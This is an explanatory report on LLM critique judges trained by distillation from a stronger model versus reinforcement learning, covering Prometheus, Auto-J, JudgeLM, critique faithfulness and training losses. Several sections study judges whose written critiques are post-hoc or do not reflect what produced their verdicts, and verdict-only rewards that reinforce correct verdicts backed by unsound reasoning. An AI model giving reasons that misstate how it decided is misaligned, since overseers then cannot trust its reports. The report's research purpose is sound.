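# Critique judges trained on a stronger model's feedback compared with judges trained by reinforcement learning

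## What a critique judge does and what it means for its critique to be faithful

A critique judge is a language model that assesses answers, usually those of other language models. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes an assessment (the critique), and ends with a score or a choice (the verdict). Developers use these judges when no program can check an answer against a key, as with medical advice, summaries, stories and advertising copy. Many papers call the judge a generative reward model (a reward model is a system whose scores are used to train another model) and call the critique a rationale, an explanation or feedback. Some newer judges write a reasoning trace, a long stretch of working text, before the critique or in place of it.

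### What goes in and what comes out

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic formats. In single-answer scoring, the judge gets a question and one answer and returns a number. In pairwise choice, it gets a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can also include a correct solution, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise choice scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Single scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and tend to shift more when the judge model changes. GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

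*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the pairwise case. The judge receives a question q and two answers, y_A and y_B, and produces a critique and a predicted label, either A or B. The training data include a reference label l that marks the better answer, so a program can compare the two labels. Without ties, a judge that guesses at random will match l half the time.

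Single-answer judges often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the judge a question, one answer and one criterion, and ask for either a true-or-false judgment or a rating from 0 to 10. In the true-or-false version, the answer's overall score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

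### Why anyone wants the critique

A critique takes more computation to produce than a verdict alone, so it needs a justification. The oldest argument for it is that a person can check it. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 comparing two answers about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. Its critique faults one answer as repetitive and credits the other with three clear examples, on interest rates, inflation and employment. A reader can confirm these points in a few seconds by looking at the two answers.

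A critique can also help improve the answer. Zhang and colleagues had a judge write feedback on a model's answer and let the model revise once, with no further training. The average score from a separate grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

In training, the verdict usually supplies the signal, and the critique matters if writing it makes the verdict more accurate, which it sometimes does. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct 14 times out of 20 with Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt, and 6 times out of 20 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Twenty judgments are very few, but they suggest that what a judge writes can change its verdict.

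Someone revising an answer needs criticism that is true, whether or not it influenced the judge's verdict. But an auditor who wants to predict how the judge will treat future answers needs to know what its verdicts depend on, which a list of true remarks does not show.

### Two ways to make a judge

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model example inputs together with the outputs it should produce, and adjusts the model's weights so that each word of those outputs becomes more probable. For judges, the example critiques and verdicts often come from a stronger model, the teacher. The smaller model that learns to reproduce them is the student, and the result is a distilled judge. (Prometheus, Auto-J and Shepherd are early models that learned from written feedback.)

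In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques and verdicts without examples to copy. A rule assigns each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The simplest rule for a judge is a verdict-only reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the critique contains. J1 is a well-known judge trained with reinforcement learning.

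Distillation trains a judge to match the teacher's critique word by word, while reinforcement learning with a verdict-only reward reinforces a critique only when the final verdict is correct.

### Consistency, soundness and faithfulness

A critique is consistent if, as written, it supports the verdict that follows it. Zhang and colleagues measure this by giving a second model the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and having it judge whether the critique supports the verdict. The second model does not have to agree with the critique or the verdict to judge them consistent.

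A critique is sound if its claims about the answers are true and bear on their quality. For example, a critique passes one test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) if it names a specific, substantive fault in the rejected answer or a specific strength that the rejected answer lacks. It fails if it only calls one answer "more accurate" or "more complete".

A critique is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human readers cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process behind a decision and will misdescribe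 some of it. Camburu, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing faithfulness with correct argument about the task, which this report calls soundness.

Suppose a user asks for a slogan of under 100 characters that names the product, a game called Tips. Two answers come back:

- Answer A: "Stressed? Play Tips and unwind in minutes."
- Answer B: "Feeling stressed? Play your favourite game before the day begins and let every last worry fade away. #StressLess"

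A is 42 characters long and names the game, while B is 112 characters long and does not. The right verdict is A, and all four judges below reach it.

| Judge | Critique and verdict | Consistent? | Sound? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A names Tips and keeps to 42 characters. B never names the product and, at 112 characters, breaks the limit. Verdict: A." | Yes | Yes | Yes: the name and the length decided it |
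| 2 | "A tells readers that the game is free, which B leaves out, and A describes the game in more detail. Verdict: A." | Yes | No: both claims are false | Unknown |
| 3 | "A names Tips and keeps to 42 characters. B never names the product and, at 112 characters, breaks the limit. Verdict: A." | Yes | Yes | No: this judge picks whichever answer comes first |
| 4 | "B paints a fuller picture of the relief the game offers, and its hashtag invites people to share it. A is bland. Verdict: A." | No | In part: fair on tone, silent on both requirements | No: these reasons favour B |

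Judges 1 and 3 wrote the same text, so reading it can't show that they reached their verdicts differently. Judge 3's critique is post-hoc, meaning it was written to fit a verdict the model had already settled on. That can happen even though the critique comes before the verdict on the page, since a model can lean towards an answer before it writes a word. To detect this, someone has to intervene by showing judge 3 the same two slogans in the opposite order and checking whether it now prefers the long one.

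Zheng and colleagues found this quirk in real judges. They showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%, and both tended to favour the first answer. This was a hard test because the answers were close in quality. Verdicts would probably be more consistent when the difference is clear, as it is between the two slogans.

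Judge 2's entry under "faithful" is open because its false claims about the slogans may or may not be why it chose A. If it misread the slogans and chose A because of the misreading, its critique accurately reports a bad reason, and an auditor can learn from it that the judge misreads short texts. If it chose A for some other reason and the false claims came afterwards, the critique is not faithful.

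The slogan case is a simplified version of one from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the original, a human expert gave four reasons for preferring one answer, including that the weaker answer left out the product name and broke the character limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the right answer, but o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons and o3-mini gave none. o3-mini credited the better answer for its emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters", and never checked the other answer's length. The paper's measure, called "rationale consistency", is closer to a measure of soundness, since it counts how many of the human's reasons the judge also gives. It doesn't count good reasons that the expert omitted, and it cannot show whether o3's character count influenced its verdict.

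Judges often reach the correct verdict but write a poor critique. When models chose between two responses, Wang, Wang and colleagues found this mismatch at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge that writes out its reasoning. Another model compared each critique with a human's critique of the same pair and counted it as poor if the two were not similar enough, so some of these critiques may have been sound but different. The mismatch was very rare when the models solved mathematics problems, where it is hard to reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

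Milder versions of Judge 4 occur when judges give scores. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes judges marking students' mathematics, and in two of its cases the judge names the student's key error but still awards too many points. The paper attributes this to judges marking more leniently than the experts do, even though they can find errors. If that is right, the critique may be faithful as far as it goes, but it lacks the step from identifying an error to deciding how many points to deduct for it.

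Consistency between a critique and its verdict is easy to measure, but it does not establish that the critique is faithful, although a contradiction is at least a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote the critique before the verdict with judges that wrote it after, and consistency was higher with the verdict first in seven of eight settings. A critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. At best it can report on a decision already made, and the judge can write it to fit that decision.

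In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested directly for post-hoc explanations. They gave judges pairs of summaries with essentially the same content and changed only the labels that said whether a language model or older software had written each one. The judges' explanations changed substantially even where the verdict stayed the same, which would be hard to explain if the stated reasons had determined the verdict. The judges were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), the task covered only summaries, and the results have no confidence intervals. As Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge, passing such a test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a judge could ignore the labels and still misreport its reasons.

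### The question, and two suspicions

Neither training method guarantees that a judge's verdict depends on its critique, because either method can produce judge 1 or judge 3. A developer who looks only at the verdicts and the quality of the critiques cannot tell which of the two judges training has produced.

Supervised fine-tuning may teach a judge only what a critique looks like. The student may learn which phrases a good critique contains and, perhaps separately, which kinds of answer tend to win. Jacovi and Goldberg raised a version of this worry before judges of this kind existed. They observed that a system trained on examples of written explanations learns to write plausible ones, with no guarantee that they will be faithful. They were discussing a separate component that explains another model's decision after the fact. A distilled judge writes its critique first and can read it back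 before giving the verdict, so the worry applies only in part. How far it applies depends on whether the student learns the teacher's checking (counting the characters, looking for the name) as well as its wording.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict may teach a judge that its critique doesn't matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnGRICH* that with only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily be right with an unreliable critique, and training then reinforces that critique along with the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) calls these cases "spurious correctness". All four slogan judges would receive the full reward, including the one that argued for the wrong slogan. The reward should still favour real checking in the long run if a judge that counts the characters is right more often over thousands of comparisons than one that guesses. But that holds only if checking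 raises accuracy more than simpler habits do, such as preferring the shorter answer, and only if the judge does its checking in the critique, where a reader can see it.

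## How judges are trained on written feedback: Prometheus, Auto-J and Shepherd

In 2023, a researcher who wanted a language model to grade answers usually paid OpenAI for GPT-4. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that grading four model families, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. OpenAI could also change the model at any time, which made old scores hard to reproduce. Several groups therefore built their own judges by fine-tuning small open models on written critiques.

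What a fine-tuned judge learns depends on who wrote its training critiques, what information the writer already had, and whether the verdict came before or after the critique. Prometheus, Auto-J and Shepherd differ on all three points, but the differences are easy to miss because their training critiques look much alike.

### Critiques written by people

A team at Meta released Shepherd in August 2023, having trained it on feedback from people rather than from a stronger model. Most of its roughly 8,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from 16 of the more serious forums on Reddit, such as AskHistorians and AskDocs (Wang, Yu and colleagues, *Shepherd*, 2023). The team treated a post's title as the question, a top-level comment as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

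Many forum replies are jokes or further questions, so Wang and colleagues kept a reply only if it contained words such as "agree", "wrong" or "incorrect", or if the person who wrote the original answer edited that answer afterwards. To weed out mistaken critiques, they then required any reply that called an answer wrong to have a net vote above 2 and above the answer's own. On an expert forum, readers' votes are a fair guide to whether a critique is correct, but they don't prove it.

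Annotators wrote the remaining 1,317 examples for $8 each. For each example, they saw the correct answer beside a candidate answer, often written by a language model, and described any errors in the candidate. In an example about making clay at home, the annotator points out that the answer lists "baking power" instead of baking soda. Shepherd's training template has fields for the question, the answer and the feedback, but none for the correct answer, so Shepherd had to learn to find errors without seeing it.

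Shepherd writes a paragraph of prose, which usually includes an overall judgment such as "The response is not accurate", but it gives no score and makes no formal choice. Human raters graded this feedback from 1 to 7, where a 2 meant that the feedback had called a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Shepherd received more 7s than ChatGPT, but also more 2s. It is an imitation-trained critic but not a distilled judge, because it has no stronger model as its teacher and gives no separate verdict to compare with the critique.

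Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained from Meta's LLaMA model, did well for its size. When people compared feedback on 352 answers, Shepherd won 59.7% of the time against SelFee, a critic with the same base model and 178,000 training examples obtained from ChatGPT. It won 49.6% of the time against ChatGPT itself. A small set of human critiques can evidently compete with a much larger set of machine-written ones, although the two sets also differ in subject and format.

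### GPT-4 as teacher, with human choices as a filter

In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (October 2023), Li, Sun and colleagues introduced Auto-J, a judge trained on GPT-4's feedback. They sorted users' requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning a trip or correcting code, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the responses. The criteria for a plan include whether its steps are realistic and whether it covers budget and logistics.

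The pairs of answers came from public datasets in which people had already picked the better answer or declared a tie. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the request, both answers and the criteria for that scenario, but not the human choice. They asked it to name only the criteria that distinguished the two answers, add any other factors that did, and end with a decision consistent with its comparison. When GPT-4's decision differed from the human one, they discarded the example and its critique. They kept at most 100 examples per scenario, for a total of 3,436 pairs.

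Every critique in this set therefore ends in a verdict that matches a person's. Like a reward based only on the verdict, the filter keeps a poor critique if its verdict is right, but it runs only once, on the teacher's text, before the student trains on it. In a later test GPT-4 matched human choices on only 62.3% of pairs, so the filter probably removed many examples.

Li and colleagues used a different pipeline for single answers because they had found that GPT-4 stuck too closely to the criteria when it graded one answer at a time. They had GPT-4 write one critique with the criteria and another without them, then merge the two and add a rating from 1 to 10. They collected 960 of these merged critiques. They had no human ratings to filter these against, so the verdicts are GPT-4's alone. They also told GPT-4 to write only about shortcomings, so the critiques leave out what an answer did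 well and don't show why it earned a 7 rather than a 5.

The student, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, was trained without the criteria in its input. Li and colleagues had first tried including them, but the resulting models often just paraphrased the list. Without it, the student had to learn the criteria from the critiques. When Auto-J compares two emails, it generates headings such as "tone" and "personalization" itself, whereas GPT-4 was given a list of criteria.

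In the pairwise format, Auto-J lists the factors that separate the answers, writes a verdict such as "So, the final decision is Response 2", and adds a few closing remarks, so most of the critique comes before the verdict. To discourage a preference for whichever answer comes first, Li and colleagues trained on each pair in both orders. On test pairs, Auto-J kept its verdict 83.4% of the time when the order was swapped, close to GPT-4's 85.9%. The next best judge's rate was 69.9%.

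In their main test, Li and colleagues used 1,392 pairs of responses and counted a judge as right only if it matched the human choice with the pair shown in both orders. Auto-J agreed with people about 55% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, 42.7% for ChatGPT and 46.1% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is more than five times Auto-J's size. Li and colleagues also trained a version on the same training pairs to give only a verdict, without a critique. It scored 55.0%, against 54.8% for Auto-J in that comparison, so learning to write critiques made almost no difference to the accuracy of the verdicts.

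Auto-J's critiques won comparisons against GPT-4's, with both GPT-4 and people as graders. Li and colleagues suspect that Auto-J's tidy structure swayed GPT-4, which declared far fewer ties than the people did. One critique they showcase also gives some reason for caution. In it, Auto-J gave a grilled salmon recipe 5 out of 10 and criticized it for lacking specific cooking times and detail on how to tell when the fish is done. The critique fits a middling score, but these two main complaints are weak or false, because the recipe gives times for both sides and tells the cook to wait until "the fish flakes easily with a fork".

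### Feedback written for a score fixed in advance

For Prometheus, also from October 2023, Kim and colleagues chose a score first, then had GPT-4 write an answer that deserved that score and feedback explaining it. The usual order is to collect answers first and then ask GPT-4 to grade them.

Kim and colleagues began by writing 50 rubrics, each with a criterion, such as whether a non-expert could understand the answer, and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, with a reference answer worth a 5 for each instruction. Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-4 each instruction with its rubric, its reference answer and a target score, and asked it to "generate a response that would get a score of" that number, together with "corresponding feedback". Repeating this for all five scores produced 100,000 answers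 with feedback, 20,000 for each score.

For the Tips slogans, GPT-4 would receive the request for a slogan and an instruction to write one that deserves a 2 out of 5 for following instructions. It would write a slogan that leaves out the product's name, then feedback that points out the omission. The feedback would probably be sound, because GPT-4 introduced the fault deliberately. But GPT-4 would not have had to score the slogan, and the feedback can't be the reason for the score, which was set first.

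Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to write the feedback, then a fixed marker that announces the result, then the score. The models received the same input as GPT-4, except for the score and a target length. The marker helped keep the output from breaking down in use.

Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to end every piece of feedback with a sentence containing the phrase "So the overall score is", followed by the number. Some of Prometheus's published outputs end this way. A judge that has learned this pattern writes its score in the feedback and can then copy it after the marker. Any test of whether the feedback influences the score must first remove that sentence, or it will mostly detect copying.

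GPT-4's answers apparently did not always merit their intended scores. Kim and colleagues built a test set in the same way and had GPT-4 grade the answers without knowing those scores. Its grades had a Pearson correlation of about 0.74 with the intended scores, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Prometheus, which was trained on GPT-4's feedback, reached 0.86.

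GPT-4's inconsistency explains only some of that gap, because its repeated gradings of other test sets correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.95. Prometheus had also learned to recognize answers that GPT-4 had written to earn a particular score, such as a 2, which helps little with answers that weren't written that way. On three test sets with answers from ordinary chatbots, the 13-billion-parameter Prometheus correlated with GPT-4's grades at only about 0.47.

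The best-known result for Prometheus is its correlation of 0.897 with human scores on 45 answers, none of them about mathematics or code. On the same answers, GPT-4 reached 0.882 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 reached 0.392. This test was very small. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) reports a weaker result for the same model on FLASK, a larger and more varied set of answers. Its correlation with human scores there was 0.449, against 0.679 for a newer version of GPT-4.

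Kim and colleagues also asked people which judge wrote the better feedback. Prometheus won 58.62% of the comparisons with GPT-4 and 79.57% of those with GPT-3.5. Annotators who rejected GPT-4's feedback mostly called it too general or abstract, while those who rejected Prometheus's mostly found it too critical. Nine annotators, split into three groups, each saw 45 items, so the lead over GPT-4 is based on few judgments. The comparison also measures how good the feedback looks to a reader, not how faithful it is.

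A judge's written feedback can be confident and consistent with its score even when both are wrong. In one published example, the answer under review is a program that should count how often a particular word appears in a file but, because of a bug, counts every word. GPT-4 found the bug and gave the program a 3. Prometheus called it correct, efficient and easy to maintain, and gave it a 5.

Kim and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus to give scores without feedback. Its correlation with the planned scores fell from 0.860 to 0.668 on test answers made by the same recipe as the training data, but only from 0.457 to 0.413 on one of the outside test sets. Auto-J's verdicts had not got worse without critiques. The difference may be partly because GPT-4 wrote Prometheus's feedback and answers together to match the same score, so the feedback is more closely tied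 to the score than a critique of an existing answer would be. Removing the reference answer instead of the feedback lowered Prometheus's correlation on the matching test set by a similar amount, to 0.642.

Prometheus 2, from 2024, can also choose between two answers. Kim and colleagues formed every pair of the five answers GPT-4 had written for each instruction, which gave 200,000 comparisons. The existing scores decided the winner, so an answer written to earn a 4 beat one written to earn a 2. GPT-4 then described what the two answers had in common and how they differed, so here too the verdict came before the written comparison.

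They trained one copy of the base model to score single answers and another to choose between pairs, and then merged the two. In the simplest version of merging, each weight in the final model is an average of the two copies' weights:

θ_final = α × θ_score + (1 − α) × θ_pair

Here α sets the weight given to the scoring copy. The released models use a variant that performed better. With newer base models from Mistral, the correlation with human scores on FLASK rose to 0.545 for the smaller version and 0.555 for the larger. On Auto-J's own test pairs, excluding ties, the smaller version matched human judgments 75.1% of the time, slightly below Auto-J's 76.6%.

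Results outside such test sets vary with the task. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, used the larger version to flag wrong answers to questions about supplied documents, with no reference answer to help. Prometheus 2 was one of the two best methods on questions about medical abstracts, but of little use on questions that required counting and arithmetic. (Cleanlab, which makes one of the competing methods, hosts the code for the comparison.)

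### Scores before reasons

JudgeLM, another judge from October 2023, gives its scores before its reasons. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, collected 105,000 tasks and paired answers to them, mostly from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and gave its reasons. Zhu and colleagues trained judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of the tasks and kept the rest for testing.

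In a sample from JudgeLM's training data, the question is how many albums a band would have made if it had released two more. One answer is "4", which is correct, and the other breaks off in mid-sentence. The judgment gives the scores first, 10 and 1, and then explains them. The higher score decides the winner, so a user who only needs the verdict can stop the model before it writes any reasons. This makes JudgeLM fast, and the smallest version judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

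It also means that the reasons cannot affect the scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text that is already there. Let x be the question and the answers, s the score or scores, and c the critique. The probability that JudgeLM produces a given s and c is

P(s, c | x) = P(s | x) × P(c | x, s)

The factor for the score, P(s | x), does not contain c. If someone rewrites the critique or deletes it, the score stays the same. A judge that writes its critique first works differently:

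P(c, s | x) = P(c | x) × P(s | x, c)

When the judge writes the critique before the score, the score can depend on the critique, but it doesn't have to. If P(s | x, c) is the same for every critique c the judge might write, the critique has no effect on the score s, just as if the judge had written it afterwards.

JudgeLM learns to score and to explain with the same weights, so training it to explain may change how it scores. Any such change would come from the whole training set, not from the explanation it prints under a particular score.

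Zhu and colleagues also found that the teacher, GPT-4, changed its scores for most examples when they added a reference answer. A student trained without reference answers judged poorly when given one, and a student trained with them judged poorly without one. They therefore trained the student on a mix of both kinds of example, giving it a reference answer exactly when GPT-4 had received one. Auto-J's training did not match the inputs in this way, since GPT-4 received the criteria and the student did not.

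JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on more than 90% of test pairs. Zhu and colleagues presented this alongside the 82% agreement between people that Zheng and colleagues had measured. The two figures are hard to compare because the first measures how well a student model reproduces its own teacher's scores, while the second measures how often independent people reach the same opinion.

A judge can give its critique and verdict in a different order from the one used to produce its training data. Prometheus writes its feedback before its score, but GPT-4 already had the score when it wrote the training feedback. The table therefore lists the source of the training verdict separately from the output order.

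| Judge | Training examples | Who wrote the critiques | Where the training verdict came from | What the writer saw and the student did not | Order of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | About 8,000 | Forum users and paid annotators | No separate verdict | The correct answer (annotators only) | Critique only |
| Auto-J | 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers | GPT-4 | GPT-4's own decision; pairs discarded if people had chosen differently | Criteria for the scenario | Critique, verdict, short closing remarks |
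| Prometheus | 100,000 | GPT-4 | A score fixed before GPT-4 wrote the answer | The score | Critique, then score |
| Prometheus 2 (pairs) | 200,000 | GPT-4 | The fixed scores of the two answers | The fixed scores decided the winner; the student saw neither | Critique, then choice |
| JudgeLM | 100,000 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's own scores | Nothing | Scores, then optional critique |

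## Why copying critiques can leave the verdict disconnected from them

Auto-J and Prometheus write the critique before the verdict, so the verdict can depend on it. But a student model trained by supervised fine-tuning can learn to reproduce both without using the critique to reach the verdict.

### How little the verdict counts

Fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the student gives the teacher's text a low probability. Let x be the question and answers, c the teacher's critique and v the teacher's verdict. For a judge that writes its critique first, the loss on one training example has two terms:

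loss = −log P(c | x) − log P(v | x, c)

The first term measures how well the student predicts the critique from the input, summed over the critique's tokens. The second measures how well it predicts the verdict from the input and the critique. The verdict is often a single token, such as "2" or "A".

With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A loss of 1 nat on a token means that the student gave that token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.3 nats means about 74%. Suppose a critique has 250 tokens with an average loss of 1 nat each, and the verdict is one token with a loss of 0.3 nats. The verdict then accounts for about 0.1% of the total loss of 250.3 nats. A student that gives each of two possible verdicts a 50% probability loses 0.69 nats on the verdict, which is the most it can reduce its loss by learning to judge perfectly. Lowering its loss on the critique's wording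 by 0.3% would reduce the total by about as much.

The student can still learn the verdict despite its small share of the loss. Much of the critique's loss can never go away, because the teacher could have written "clear" instead of "easy to follow", and no student can predict with certainty which it chose. Training still adjusts the student's prediction of the verdict token, and distilled judges learn to give fairly accurate verdicts. But a developer can learn almost nothing about the verdicts from a fall in the total loss, and even less about how the student reaches them.

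### When ignoring the critique costs nothing

If the student can already predict the teacher's verdict from the question and answers, P(v | x, c) is equally high whether or not the student uses the critique, so the loss is the same either way. Giving the verdict 100 times more weight would penalize wrong verdicts more, but it still wouldn't penalize a student that reaches the right verdict while ignoring its critique.

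Information theory sets a limit on how much the critique can help. Let H(V | X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach on the verdict from the input alone, and H(V | X, C) the lowest it could reach with the critique as well. The critique can save at most the difference:

H(V | X) − H(V | X, C)

If every input in the training set has exactly one verdict, a student with unlimited ability could predict that verdict perfectly from the input alone. Both quantities are then zero, so the critique doesn't make the verdict any easier to predict.

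The main reply to this argument is that real students have limited ability. A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it may be unable to reach some verdicts in one step. If it writes an intermediate result in the critique, later tokens can build on that result. Suppose two slogans have 97 and 104 characters and the limit is 100. A small model probably can't tell immediately which one is too long, so it may have to count in writing, and its verdict then has to depend on the count. The Tips slogans have 42 and 112 characters, so it can tell without counting that B is much longer.

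The difference shows up in the loss. Take two students that would both give the right verdict a probability of 99% if they used the critique:

| Student | Probability of the right verdict from the input alone | Verdict loss without the critique | Verdict loss with the critique | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the verdict easy | 95% | 0.05 nats | 0.01 nats | 0.04 nats |
| Finds the verdict hard | 60% | 0.51 nats | 0.01 nats | 0.50 nats |

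The student that finds the verdict hard gains about 12 times as much from using the critique. Imitation can therefore produce a verdict disconnected from the critique, but it doesn't have to. The risk should be greatest when the student is capable, the verdicts are easy to guess, or a surface feature such as length predicts them well.

### Ignored critiques and post-hoc critiques

A judge's verdict can depend directly on the input, with no effect from the critique. This seems to have happened with judge 4 in the slogan example, where the critique supported B but the verdict was A. The failure is usually harder to see, because a critique and a verdict based on the same input tend to agree even when the critique doesn't affect the verdict.

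When a judge writes a post-hoc critique, it writes the critique to fit its initial preference and then bases its verdict on that critique. The verdict therefore depends on the text, and might well change if the critique were replaced with one that favoured the other answer. But the stated reasons did not produce the initial preference.

If a judge names its score at the end of the critique, as Prometheus sometimes does, its final score will rarely differ from the one in the critique, since the judge can copy it. This doesn't prevent post-hoc critiques. It also moves the decision into the critique, where the score may not depend on the reasons given before it.

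Imitation may even encourage post-hoc critiques, because a student can predict the teacher's critique more easily if it already has a good idea of the verdict. If the teacher gave an answer a 2 out of 5, its critique will probably open with a complaint, and a student that predicts a low score will assign that opening a higher probability. Suppose that settling on a verdict early lowers the average loss on the critique from 1 nat per token to 0.99. Over 250 tokens, this reduces the loss by 2.5 nats, about eight times the verdict's contribution in the earlier example. The effect should be strongest with data like that of Prometheus, where GPT-4 had the score before it wrote the feedback. This argument is based on the form of the loss, and experiments are needed to measure how strongly the effect influences real judges.

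### Training a student to need its rationale

The most direct evidence on students ignoring their own reasoning comes from question answering, where the student writes a rationale and then an answer. The loss has the same two terms as in critique training, although these tasks involve no judging.

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 rationales that the teacher model, GPT-3, had written for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning. Of the rationales, 42% added no information beyond the question, and 37% did not justify the answer. In such examples the answer does not follow from the rationale before it, so training on them does little to teach a student model to base its answers on its rationales.

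For their main experiments they used GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, as the teacher, and gave it each question with the correct answer. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, the teacher observed that the back is part of the body and "not a fruit", and concluded that the person would not enjoy it. To get better rationales, Wang and colleagues favoured tokens that became more probable when the teacher saw the correct answer. For a question q, a correct answer a and an altered answer a′, they chose the token t with the highest value of

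log P(t | q, a) + log [P(t | q, a) / P(t | q, a′)]

The first part keeps the text fluent. The second favours words that fit the correct answer better than the altered one, which was blank or wrong. When the altered answer was wrong, the teacher wrote that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain would be unable to pick strawberries. Human raters found that 63% of these rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of those from ordinary decoding, though the raters' agreement with each other was only fair.

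Even with a better teacher, the student can still learn to predict the answer from the question alone, so Wang and colleagues added counterfactual training. They prompted the teacher to justify a wrong answer, then trained the student to give that answer when shown the rationale. For the strawberry question, the teacher might write that light exercise eases back pain, and the student would have to answer "yes". Since the same question now appears with two different answers, the student can no longer rely on the question alone. In the notation above, the training raises H(V | X), so using the rationale can improve the student's predictions.

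One weakness of the design is that a keyword marks each example as factual or counterfactual. On a yes-or-no question, the student could learn to flip its usual answer whenever the counterfactual keyword appears, without using the rationale. This shortcut works less well with five options, because the keyword rules out the right answer but leaves four wrong ones.

To measure the result, Wang and colleagues used simulatability. They trained a second model, the simulator, to predict the student's answers, and compared its accuracy with and without the student's rationale:

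simulatability = accuracy(question and rationale) − accuracy(question alone)

If the simulator predicts 60% of the answers from the questions alone and 75% from the questions and rationales together, simulatability is 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it is closer to what this report calls consistency, because a post-hoc rationale that points clearly to the answer will score well.

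On four datasets, students scored higher when they learned from the improved rationales, and higher still when counterfactual training was added, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Plain distillation also did reasonably well. The teacher, GPT-NeoX, often scored much lower than its students when it was prompted to reason before answering.

Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether a student's answer depended on its rationale. They randomly replaced half the tokens in the rationale and had the student answer from the damaged text. A student trained on human-written rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy on a set of five-option questions, so it had largely ignored its rationale. This student was also slightly more accurate than the others. Students with counterfactual training lost more accuracy when their rationales were damaged and gained more when given better ones. The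 same pattern appeared on a true-or-false dataset, so the students had probably not relied entirely on the keyword.

Larger students were more accurate but had lower simulatability. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at answering without their rationales. This fits the reply about limited ability, because a student that can reach the answer in one step has less need for its rationale. The measure may also explain part of the drop. If a larger student's answers are easier to predict from the question alone, the simulator has less room to improve when it sees the rationale. Counterfactual training raised simulatability at every size they tried.

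### Later measurements of students' rationales

Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ChatGPT's rationales for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On held-out questions from the same tasks, the model trained on rationales scored 54.2%, compared with 51.5% for one trained on answers alone. On four other benchmarks, however, the model trained on rationales averaged about 39%, and the one trained on answers alone averaged about 47%. This gives little support to the reply about limited ability, since the model did better on unfamiliar questions when it answered directly.

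Dai and colleagues suspected that students settle on a "preset answer" after reading the question and that this distorts the rationale. Their method, CasCoD, trains the student to write the rationale without the answer in one step, and to answer from the question and rationale in another. The ordinary loss has the same two terms, apart from adjustable weights and some formatting differences, and neither term penalizes a student for ignoring its rationale. Even so, accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks rose well above that of plain distillation. Accuracy varied fairly little with the weights and was best with 1% to 30% of the weight on the answer, so the gain did not come from emphasizing the answer more.

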